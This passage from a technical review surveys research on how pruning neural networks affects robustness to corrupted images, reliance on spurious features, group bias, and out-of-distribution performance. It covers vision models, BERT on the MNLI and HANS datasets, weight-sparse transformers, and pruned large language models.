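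Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked instead how much of a network one can safely remove. They defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights one can remove without raising test error by more than half a percentage point. They pruned in rounds, retraining the network fully after each one, and measured the prune potential on clean images and on corrupted images, averaging the latter over many corruptions.

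| Network | Training data | Prune potential, clean | Prune potential, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

Noise was again the worst case. For ResNet-20, the prune potential fell almost to zero under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, while JPEG compression hardly changed it. Removing whole filters instead of single weights gave a lower prune potential and larger errors.

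Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine of the corruptions to the training images and tested on the others. They could again remove about 85% of ResNet-20's weights, although the prune potential stayed low for some of the new corruptions. A pruned network can therefore be robust if its training prepares it for the shift. But the test was fairly easy, because the training and test corruptions both included noise, blur, weather effects and digital defects. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

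### Gains after repeated retraining

Diffenderfer and colleagues compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with about 90% of the weights removed. Learning-rate rewinding works like the lottery ticket procedure, but each round keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Edge-popup keeps the weights at their random initial values and learns only a mask.

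| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Prune once, then fine-tune | 94.1% | 71.5% |
| Gradual pruning | 94.0% | 72.9% |
| Lottery ticket | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6% | 76.1% |
| Edge-popup | 94.1% | 76.0% |

To find out what made rewinding work, they started from simple fine-tuning at 95% sparsity and added one change at a time. Fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning rate raised it to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%.

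By the paper's formula, 13 of these rounds take about 2,100 passes through the data, compared with 160 for the dense network. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training instead of the sparsity. A dense network with the same number of learning-rate restarts would have been a fairer baseline. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, though, because edge-popup did almost as well without repeated rounds.

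Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, avoided this problem by training the sparse networks for as long as the dense ones. They used dynamic sparse training, which changes the mask during training. In nine combinations of network and dataset, including two with video, the best sparse method beat dense training on corrupted data by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10-C and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for dense training.

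These networks were only slightly sparse. The summary results use 40% sparsity for the three smaller image datasets and 10% for ImageNet and video, so they do not contradict the losses Hooker and colleagues found at 90%. Wu and colleagues leave improving robustness at high sparsity to future work.

### Why the results differ

The pruning method explains part of the disagreement, since pruning once and fine-tuning did worse than rewinding on the same network. But gradual pruning gave very different results in two of the studies. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-50 lost an average of 7.3 points over the twelve ImageNet corruptions, while ResNet-18 lost only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10-C.

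A likely reason is how much capacity remains for the task. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and after pruning it still has about 22 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. ResNet-50 has about 25 million, but after pruning it has only about two for each ImageNet training image, and it has to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten. Diffenderfer and colleagues similarly limit their claim to networks that are sufficiently overparameterized before pruning.

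The results of Liebenwein and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. They restarted the learning rate after each round, much like the most successful method in the table above, and still found losses. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, so its losses are not surprising. But VGG16 is larger than ResNet-18, and its prune potential still fell by 17 points.

Their criterion also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. A prune potential of 80.9% means that, under a typical corruption, removing about four-fifths of VGG16's weights lowers accuracy by at most half a point. Someone who compared the dense network with one at 80% sparsity might have concluded that pruning did little harm.

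A network that is worse on clean images will usually be worse on corrupted ones, even if it is no more sensitive to the corruption. In the experiment of Hooker and colleagues, the network at 90% sparsity was already 4.1 points behind on clean images. Liebenwein and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. For ResNet-20, removing weights still increased this difference by around 2 points, and removing filters increased it by around 3. Sparsity can therefore increase sensitivity to corruption as well as lower overall accuracy.

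Data augmentation, which alters the training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes, has a much larger effect than any of these. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered copies of each image. In the experiments of Diffenderfer and colleagues, it raised the dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Removing 90% of the weights with learning-rate rewinding added another 0.6 points.

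Augmentation can also improve robustness to one corruption while reducing it to another. Training on images with added Gaussian noise raised the dense network's accuracy under that noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 88.2% to 81.9%. An average over many corruptions therefore depends on which ones the benchmark includes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the disagreement about weights. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) examined pruned convolutional networks and vision transformers on 17 datasets of distorted images, and found that smaller models were generally more stable under pruning than larger ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that a large starting network protects against losses. However, the study covered only two models of each type and one pruning method, and a model can be stable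 under pruning without being accurate. The study leaves the effect of pruning on generalization to future work.

Two studies from October 2026 examine a different kind of pruning, called token pruning. Many current vision models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a token, a list of numbers. Token pruning discards some of these tokens to save computation but does not change the network's weights.

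*When and What to Prune?* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot. With 32 tokens per image instead of 256, the robot succeeded in 84.5% of 10,030 task variants, compared with 85.7% without pruning. The variants changed the camera, lighting, background and other conditions. The researchers had tuned their method only on the standard tasks. Image noise produced the largest gap between the pruned and unpruned models, at 1.5 points.

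*VTC-AUDIT* (2026) found larger effects in models that answer questions about images. On questions about charts, one compression method had an average failure rate of 21.9% when it chose tokens from a distorted image, but 7.2% when it kept the tokens it had chosen from the clean image. On POPE, another question-answering test, the rates were 2.2% and 1.3%. Restoring the clean content of the chosen tokens did not fix most of the failures, which suggests that the method had often discarded the wrong parts of the image.

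Weight pruning cannot fail this way, because it applies the same mask to every image. But the results again show that how much pruning hurts performance under shift depends on the task, and that a single benchmark may not reveal the harm.

### Noise is not a test for spurious features

A network can be very robust to corruption and still rely entirely on a spurious feature. Suppose a classifier for Colored MNIST averages the color over all 784 pixels. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every pixel, the average changes by about 0.3/28, or 0.01. The noise would hardly affect the classifier's predictions, but reversing the colors would make most of them wrong. A classifier that uses the thin strokes of the digits could do much worse under noise but much better when the colors change.

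Corruption benchmarks cannot detect this problem because they leave the correlation in place. If cows usually stand on grass in the clean test images, they also do in the blurred or noisy versions. Detecting whether a model relies on the grass requires images of cows on other backgrounds.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for their gains shows why the difference matters. When they removed fine detail from test images, the sparse networks kept more of their accuracy than the dense ones, but when they removed coarse structure, the two did about equally well. They conclude that dynamic sparse training makes networks rely less on fine detail, where much of the noise is.

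Relying less on fine detail helps with noise, but spurious features are often coarse. In the Waterbirds dataset, the color of a water background fills much of the image, while telling similar birds apart may depend on details of the beak or feathers. A network that uses less fine detail could therefore rely more on the background.

An experiment by Liebenwein and colleagues suggests that a pruned network usually relies on the same evidence as the dense network it came from. They kept only the 10% of pixels in each image that mattered most to a dense ResNet-20. Networks pruned from it could still classify the images confidently, but a dense network trained separately could not. The pruned networks stopped resembling the dense one only when they were pruned so heavily that ordinary accuracy fell. If the dense network relies on the background, its pruned versions probably do too.

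### Losses on small groups

Average accuracy can also hide which images a pruned network gets wrong. On ImageNet, 90% sparsity lowered overall accuracy by 4.1 points. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than this, and that a minority of classes accounted for most of the loss.

They also looked for images on which the majority prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the dense ones. These made up 10% of the ImageNet test set. Even the dense networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44% of such images required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the other images. Another 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the changed predictions are weak evidence about the network's quality.

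*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) studied groups of people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to predict 40 attributes together, such as wearing a necktie or having an oval face, and removed between 80 and 99.5% of the weights. Pruning did not reduce average accuracy, which was 90.4% for the dense network and 91.5% at 98 and 99% sparsity, so a worse average could not explain any harm to particular groups.

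Their main measure is bias amplification. For an attribute that is more common among men, it is

(share of men among people predicted to have the attribute) − (share of men among people who have it).

If 80% of the people with neckties are men, but 85% of the people the network labels as wearing one are men, the amplification is 0.05. A positive value suggests that the network uses a person's sex to predict the necktie, which is a form of reliance on a spurious feature. The measure doesn't show what would happen if the correlation were reversed.

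Bias amplification hardly changed up to about 90% sparsity, rose slightly by 95%, and increased more clearly after that. On average, the sparsest networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute 81% as often as it occurred, compared with 90% for dense networks. Adjusting the decision threshold for each attribute almost eliminated the amplification up to 90% sparsity. This required validation data, but no retraining or information about groups.

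The training task sometimes mattered more than pruning. A dense network that learned only to recognize oval faces had a bias amplification of 0.15 with respect to sex, while one that learned all 40 attributes had 0.04 for the same attribute. Pruning had little further effect on the single-task networks.

These results are more favorable to pruning than those of Hooker and colleagues, whose CelebA networks lost 0.7 points of accuracy at 90% sparsity and 3.8 points at 99%. Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better accuracy to a longer training schedule and to global pruning, which can remove more weights from some layers than from others. They still found more bias at the highest sparsity levels, where pruning would have looked harmless from average accuracy alone.

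### A planted feature

Iofinova and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the colored digits. They altered some of the training portraits, either by adding a small yellow square or by turning them gray. For the attributes blond hair and smiling, they altered 95% of the portraits with the attribute and 5% of those without it. For oval faces and big noses, which are harder to recognize, they used 65% and 35%. In the test set, the alteration was equally common with and without the attribute.

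The dense networks had high bias amplification with respect to the planted feature, and for some attributes it rose slightly with sparsity. Ordinary pruning did not remove the planted feature, as we would expect, because weight sparsity does not imply feature sparsity.

### Model size and memorized exceptions

Pruning might still help by making the network smaller, even if it doesn't remove spurious features directly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a model much larger than necessary to fit the training data can increase its error on minority groups, even while its average error falls. This happened even though they gave minority examples more weight in training. They attribute it to overparameterized models favoring solutions that require memorizing fewer examples.

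Suppose, for example, that a network could classify 90% of the Waterbirds training images from the bird alone. It would then have to memorize the other 480. If it used the background instead, it would have to memorize only the 240 images in which bird and background don't match. A preference for memorizing less therefore favors the background, and memorizing those 240 images does not help the network recognize new waterbirds on land.

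Upweighting the 240 images makes little difference once the network has memorized them, because their loss is then close to zero whatever their weight. Sagawa and colleagues had more success when they discarded examples from the majority groups. In Waterbirds, keeping 56 images from each of the four groups would leave 224. Classifying by the bird would then get about 22 of them wrong, compared with 112 for the background, so a network that used the bird would have fewer images to memorize. However, this would discard 95% of the training data.

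This result concerns training that upweights minority groups, so it does not mean that larger models always rely more on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that the effect of model size under ordinary ERM is a separate question. It proves that ERM has a trade-off between the strength of the learned spurious correlation and the test loss, so relying on a spurious feature can improve in-distribution performance. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Zhou and colleagues, for example, widening a network trained with ERM slightly improved its test accuracy.

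Pruning also seems unlikely to reverse the effect that Sagawa and colleagues describe. A ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed still has about 112,000, or 23 for each Waterbirds training image, which is probably enough to memorize 240 exceptions. On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, bias amplification was highest in the networks at 99.5% sparsity, which had only about 56,000 weights and could hardly have memorized many of the images.

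Iofinova and colleagues suggest that the compact representation is the cause. As sparsity increased, the networks' predictions for different attributes became more dependent on each other. The share of variation in one attribute's predictions explained by predictions for the others rose from 31% to 36%. With fewer features, a network may have to use the same ones for several attributes, which would strengthen the correlations between its predictions.

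## Language models: subnetworks that agree in training and differ under shift

Language datasets contain spurious features too, and researchers have built test sets in which some of these features no longer predict the label. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When two sentences in MNLI share most of their words, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on the HANS test set, which contains pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor," which share every word although neither implies the other.

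Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, used these datasets to compare many subnetworks of the same trained model. The subnetworks had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS.

### Twelve masks for one model

Bhaskar and colleagues took BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which pass information between words, and one MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The mask had one entry for each head and each MLP layer, 156 in all.

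1. Freeze the fine-tuned weights.
2. Learn a mask by gradient descent, as in the oracle searches, but reward it for reproducing the full model's predictions on MNLI, without any HANS data.
3. Replace the output of each removed part with its average over the training data.
4. Repeat with 12 random seeds.

They masked whole heads because a mask over individual weights can produce behavior that the full model doesn't have, as the masks on random weights did.

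All 12 subnetworks, each with half of the model's parts removed, scored within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. The table shows how two of them did on two kinds of HANS pairs. In the second kind, the first sentence might be "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the second "The actor ran." The second sentence never follows from the first, so a model that only checked for shared words would score close to zero.

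| | Subject and object swapped | Clause taken from an "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 did better than the full model on one kind of sentence and 67 points worse on the other. Another subnetwork scored only 4.1% on the "if" sentences. MNLI accuracy is almost no help in choosing among the 12 subnetworks.

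Sparser subnetworks did worse. With 70% of their parts removed, they still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI but failed on almost every kind of HANS pair that the shortcut gets wrong. No subnetwork with more than 30% removed matched the full model on HANS. Better subnetworks may exist, since the search did not reward keeping heads that are needed only for HANS.

Bhaskar and colleagues found the same pattern on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?"

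### The heads that every subnetwork kept

One explanation would be that BERT contains two separate subnetworks, one that checks for shared words and one that compares what the sentences mean. Researchers have used competing subnetworks to explain grokking, in which a small network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. If BERT worked this way, one could extract the subnetwork that compares meaning.

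If this idea is right, subnetworks that generalize should share few parts with those that don't, and the model should get simpler when it begins to generalize, because a compact solution replaces a larger one. Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks (12 at each of two sparsity levels), whereas 12 random masks at 70% sparsity would share 0.00008 heads on average. The smallest subnetwork that could match the model on HANS grew as HANS accuracy rose during fine-tuning, while the size needed to match it on MNLI hardly changed.

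They call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them connect words that occur in both sentences, and most of the others attend to neighboring words or to the marker between the sentences. If these heads only implemented the shortcut, removing them should improve accuracy on HANS.

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
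| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three heads of the core | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing the heads that match words destroyed the model's ability to handle swapped sentences. This makes sense if later heads compare the roles of shared words that the matching heads have already found. A sparsity penalty tends to remove the later heads first, because MNLI seldom requires them, and this leaves the model with only the shortcut.

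In BERT, deleting the spurious computation also breaks the better one, which uses its output. This differs from the earlier example of a network that predicts the sign of shape + 3 · color, where deleting color leaves a working shape classifier. In one exception, removing head 10 of layer 10, which also belongs to the core, raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%.

The results were similar for RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, but partly different for GPT-2. Increasing GPT-2's sparsity from 40% to 60% raised its average accuracy on the "if" sentences from 26.9% to 33.9%. It also lowered accuracy on two kinds of pairs where the second sentence does follow, from 98.1% to 85.3% and from 92.0% to 79.9%. The sparser subnetworks may simply have answered "does not follow" more often.

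Other models do contain separate subnetworks. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training data: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules disagree on sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." By pruning attention heads, Ahuja and colleagues found a subnetwork for each rule in the same model, and the two coexisted throughout training. When they added training examples that fit only the main-clause rule, the two subnetworks no longer coexisted.

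The two grammar rules are alternatives, and neither uses the other's output, which may be why they can occupy separate subnetworks. Pretraining could also matter, but it doesn't rule out separable parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small BERT on tasks that combine two grammatical checks, such as whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is. They could often remove the subnetwork for one check and leave the other working. But they found each subnetwork using data that required only one of the checks, which a biased dataset doesn't provide.

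### Telling the search which feature is spurious

*A Win-win Deal* reached a more optimistic conclusion about BERT. In it, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) masked individual weights, of which BERT's transformer layers have 84 million, and told the search which feature to avoid. They looked for masks in three settings:

- They masked BERT after fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuned weights.
- They applied a mask to the pretrained weights and then fine-tuned the remaining ones.
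- They masked the pretrained weights and did no fine-tuning at all.

The information about the spurious feature came from a second, very simple model. For MNLI and QQP, its only inputs were five measures of word overlap, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. The product-of-experts method multiplies this model's probabilities by those of the main model, rescales the products to add up to 1, and computes the loss from them.

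Suppose there are only two labels, and the simple model gives "implies" a probability of 0.9 because the sentences share most of their words. If the main model gives each label 0.5, the combined probability of "implies" is 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if the label is "implies" and 2.30 if it isn't. Learning what word overlap already predicts would reduce the loss only a little, so the main model learns mostly from examples where word overlap predicts the wrong label.

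By pruning fine-tuned BERT with a debiasing loss, Liu and colleagues could remove up to 70% of the weights and keep at least 95% of the in-distribution performance. The subnetworks also did better on the challenge sets than the full model did after ordinary fine-tuning. Pruning with the ordinary loss brought only a small gain on HANS and PAWS.

| BERT-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary loss | 86.8% | 69.4% |
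| Full model, product of experts | 86.3% | 76.3% |
| 50% of weights removed, product of experts | 85.5% | 75.4% |
| 70% removed at once, product of experts | 77.5% | 60.2% |
| 70% removed gradually, product of experts | 84.8% | 70.2% |

The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the HANS pairs used here, so a model that relied on it entirely would score 50%. The full model did slightly better than the best subnetwork when both used product of experts, so sparsity preserved the improvement but did not cause it.

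The other two settings gave similar results. When subnetworks of the pretrained model were fine-tuned in the ordinary way, they relied less on the shortcut than the full model did, but fine-tuning them with product of experts worked clearly better. Masking the pretrained weights without fine-tuning them could match a fine-tuned BERT at sparsity levels below 50%.

Liu and colleagues also ran an oracle search, in which they added HANS training examples to the data used to find the masks. Subnetworks of the fine-tuned model then scored almost 100% on HANS at 20 to 70% sparsity. Masks on the pretrained weights also reached very high HANS accuracy, although that model had never been trained on the task, so much of the ability must have come from the mask search. The fine-tuned model's scores therefore do not prove that fine-tuning had already taught BERT to ignore word overlap.

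There are two reasons for caution about the evaluation. On PAWS, some methods scored higher at 70 to 90% sparsity while their in-distribution performance collapsed, because the classes are unbalanced and even random guessing beats a biased model there. The researchers also found that in-distribution validation selected masks from early in the search, which did worse on the challenge sets, so they considered only masks from the last 30% of the search. They chose among these by in-distribution accuracy, but they based the 30% rule on OOD performance.

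The findings on BERT are compatible because the methods differed. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads to find a subnetwork that imitated a biased model, while Liu and colleagues could change the connections within each head and penalized the shortcut directly. That penalty required no examples from HANS, but someone had to know about the word-overlap shortcut in advance.

### Lottery tickets moved between text domains

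In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) trained a small convolutional network, without pretraining, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in five product categories. They found a lottery ticket in one category, moved its mask to another, and retrained the remaining weights on 20,000 labeled reviews from the new category.

At up to 90% sparsity, masks from book and electronics reviews performed 3 to 5% worse than tickets found in the target category. Masks from CD reviews performed better than the target category's own tickets. Starting the remaining weights from new random values instead of their original ones made little difference up to about 96% sparsity.

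Desai and colleagues retrained the network on the target domain, so their experiment shows that a sparse structure can be reused, but not that a trained sparse network works on new data. If a ticket had relied on a spurious feature of book reviews, retraining could have corrected this. They do not report results for random masks of the same sparsity, so the small loss in performance may mean that the masks capture something general about reviews, or only that the task is easy for many sparse networks.

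### Transformers with one nonzero weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took weight sparsity much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero, to make the networks understandable rather than robust.

They started with a dense network, which avoids some of the difficulty of training a sparse one from the start. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each step updated all the weights, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough.

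To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and pruned each model to the smallest part that could do each task. These parts were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one that predicted code equally well.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, for a fixed total number of weights, sparser models were worse at predicting code. To match a dense model, a sparse one needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models understandable.

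The researchers did not measure OOD performance systematically, but one task came close to such a test. The model had to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Pruning revealed that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2. With 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a 10-token list with one opening bracket. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors.

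The density of brackets is thus a spurious feature that works for lists of typical length, and the model used it despite extreme weight sparsity. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Sparsity did, however, make the shortcut visible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one by one, which is much less true of dense models. A person who recognized a spurious feature by examining the weights could supply the information missing from the training data.

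### Large models pruned for efficiency

Pruning a large language model for speed can damage it so much that little performance remains to test OOD. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, averaged 72.3% on six multiple-choice tests before pruning. At 50% sparsity, three earlier pruning methods reduced that average to between 34.0% and 37.6%, close to the 33% or so expected from random guessing.

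Lighter pruning does less harm, but the harm varies between tasks. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), removing 20% of LLaMA2-7B with the Wanda-sp method lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 76.8% to 75.1%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 46.8%.

The data used to choose the mask can also matter, because the mask that does best on those data is not always the best on new tasks. *SliMOO* (2026) searches for layers to remove from Llama-3.1-70B while balancing performance on language, math, code and knowledge. It then tests the resulting mask, unchanged, on five other benchmarks. With 25% of the layers removed, the mask beat the strongest competing method by 2.0 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and by 2.7 on medical exam questions. With a third of the sublayers removed, these leads shrank to 0.7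 and 0.1 points, and a competing method was better at math, one of the areas used in the search.

Masks seem to transfer well in translation. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) used one collection of texts to choose which parts of a model to remove. As the researchers removed more, translation quality declined in much the same way on texts from quite different fields as on the original collection.

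### Removing layers to improve OOD accuracy

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing layers can improve OOD performance. Its procedure, TALE, repeatedly removes the layer whose absence most improves validation accuracy on a chosen task, and stops when no removal helps.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on math problems. On MATH500, a test similar to the fine-tuning data, TALE could not remove any layer without lowering accuracy. On the math questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. In a model with 120 billion weights, the gain was 7 points. They argue that some layers refine the model's internal representations of familiar inputs but distort its representations of unfamiliar ones.

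Some of the gain in the 8-billion-weight model may come from undoing a side effect of fine-tuning. A version of the same model fine-tuned on code scored 43.0% on the MMLU math questions before any pruning, higher than the version fine-tuned on math.

In a smaller experiment with an exactly controlled shift, a 12-layer transformer learned to continue examples of a linear function ax + b, with a and b between −1 and 1. When the test range doubled, removing layers reduced the average squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. On the original range, removing the same layers raised the error from 0.000008 to 0.0118, a nearly 1,500-fold increase. Choosing the mask by in-distribution error would therefore have kept every layer.

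TALE is close to an oracle search, because it chooses which layers to remove using labeled examples of the target task. Although it needed data from at least one shift, its choices carried over to some others. Removing the layers chosen for ranges two or three times as wide also reduced the error by 7 to 18% on ranges four to ten times as wide. Removing the layers chosen for high school math raised accuracy on high school computer science from 66% to 68%.

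### Removing an unwanted feature

If a model represented an unwanted feature in one place, a single mask could remove it for every use. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested this for racial bias in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for advice, such as how much to offer a seller for a product, and changed only the seller's name. On average, the model suggested prices 0.59 standard deviations lower for names typical of Black Americans than for names typical of white Americans.

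They scored each neuron by its contribution to the output, then switched off the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for the Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for the white-associated ones. They did the same for attention heads, with different cutoffs. The table shows the price difference that remained for each set of prompts they used to choose which neurons and heads to remove.

| Prompts used to choose | Neurons removed | Attention heads removed |
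|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The correction nearly eliminated the bias when the researchers chose the neurons in the same context they tested, but removed only about a third of it when they chose the neurons in other contexts. At least 98% of the answers remained plausible prices in every case. The neurons selected for purchases and for the other contexts overlapped by only about 12 to 16%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

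The comparison may exaggerate how much the effect weakens when the context changes. To find neurons for general use, the researchers included only those selected for all nine prompts, so they removed fewer neurons than in the product-specific test. Removing equal numbers in both tests would show how much of the weaker effect comes from the change of context.

### What counts as out of distribution

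For models trained on much of the web, it's often unclear whether a test is OOD. Sharma and colleagues note that the training distribution is unknown and probably a mixture of many sources. They therefore treated their own fine-tuning data as in-distribution, but MMLU questions may still resemble pretraining data. Small models trained from scratch avoid this uncertainty, though they may not behave like large ones.

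Testing a model on unfamiliar topics is also a weaker test than giving it examples where a shortcut fails. MNLI has a second test set with genres of text that do not occur in its training data. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed half of RoBERTa's heads and MLP layers, the 12 subnetworks averaged 84.9% on familiar genres and 84.8% on unfamiliar ones. But on sentences with subject and object swapped, the same subnetworks ranged from 46.0% to 87.0%. Someone who tested only on new genres would have judged all 12 equally robust. The tests of pruned translation models on new fields have the same weakness.

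The same problem limits invariance penalties. Text often has a source, date or genre that could serve as an environment label, but shared words may predict "implies" about equally well in fiction and in government reports. Liu and colleagues avoided needing environments by describing word overlap by hand, and Ma and colleagues did so by choosing the names. Both approaches require knowing the spurious feature beforehand.

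Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalize differently from BERT. Another problem with repeating their experiment on a current model is that the model may have trained on HANS, which has been public since 2019.
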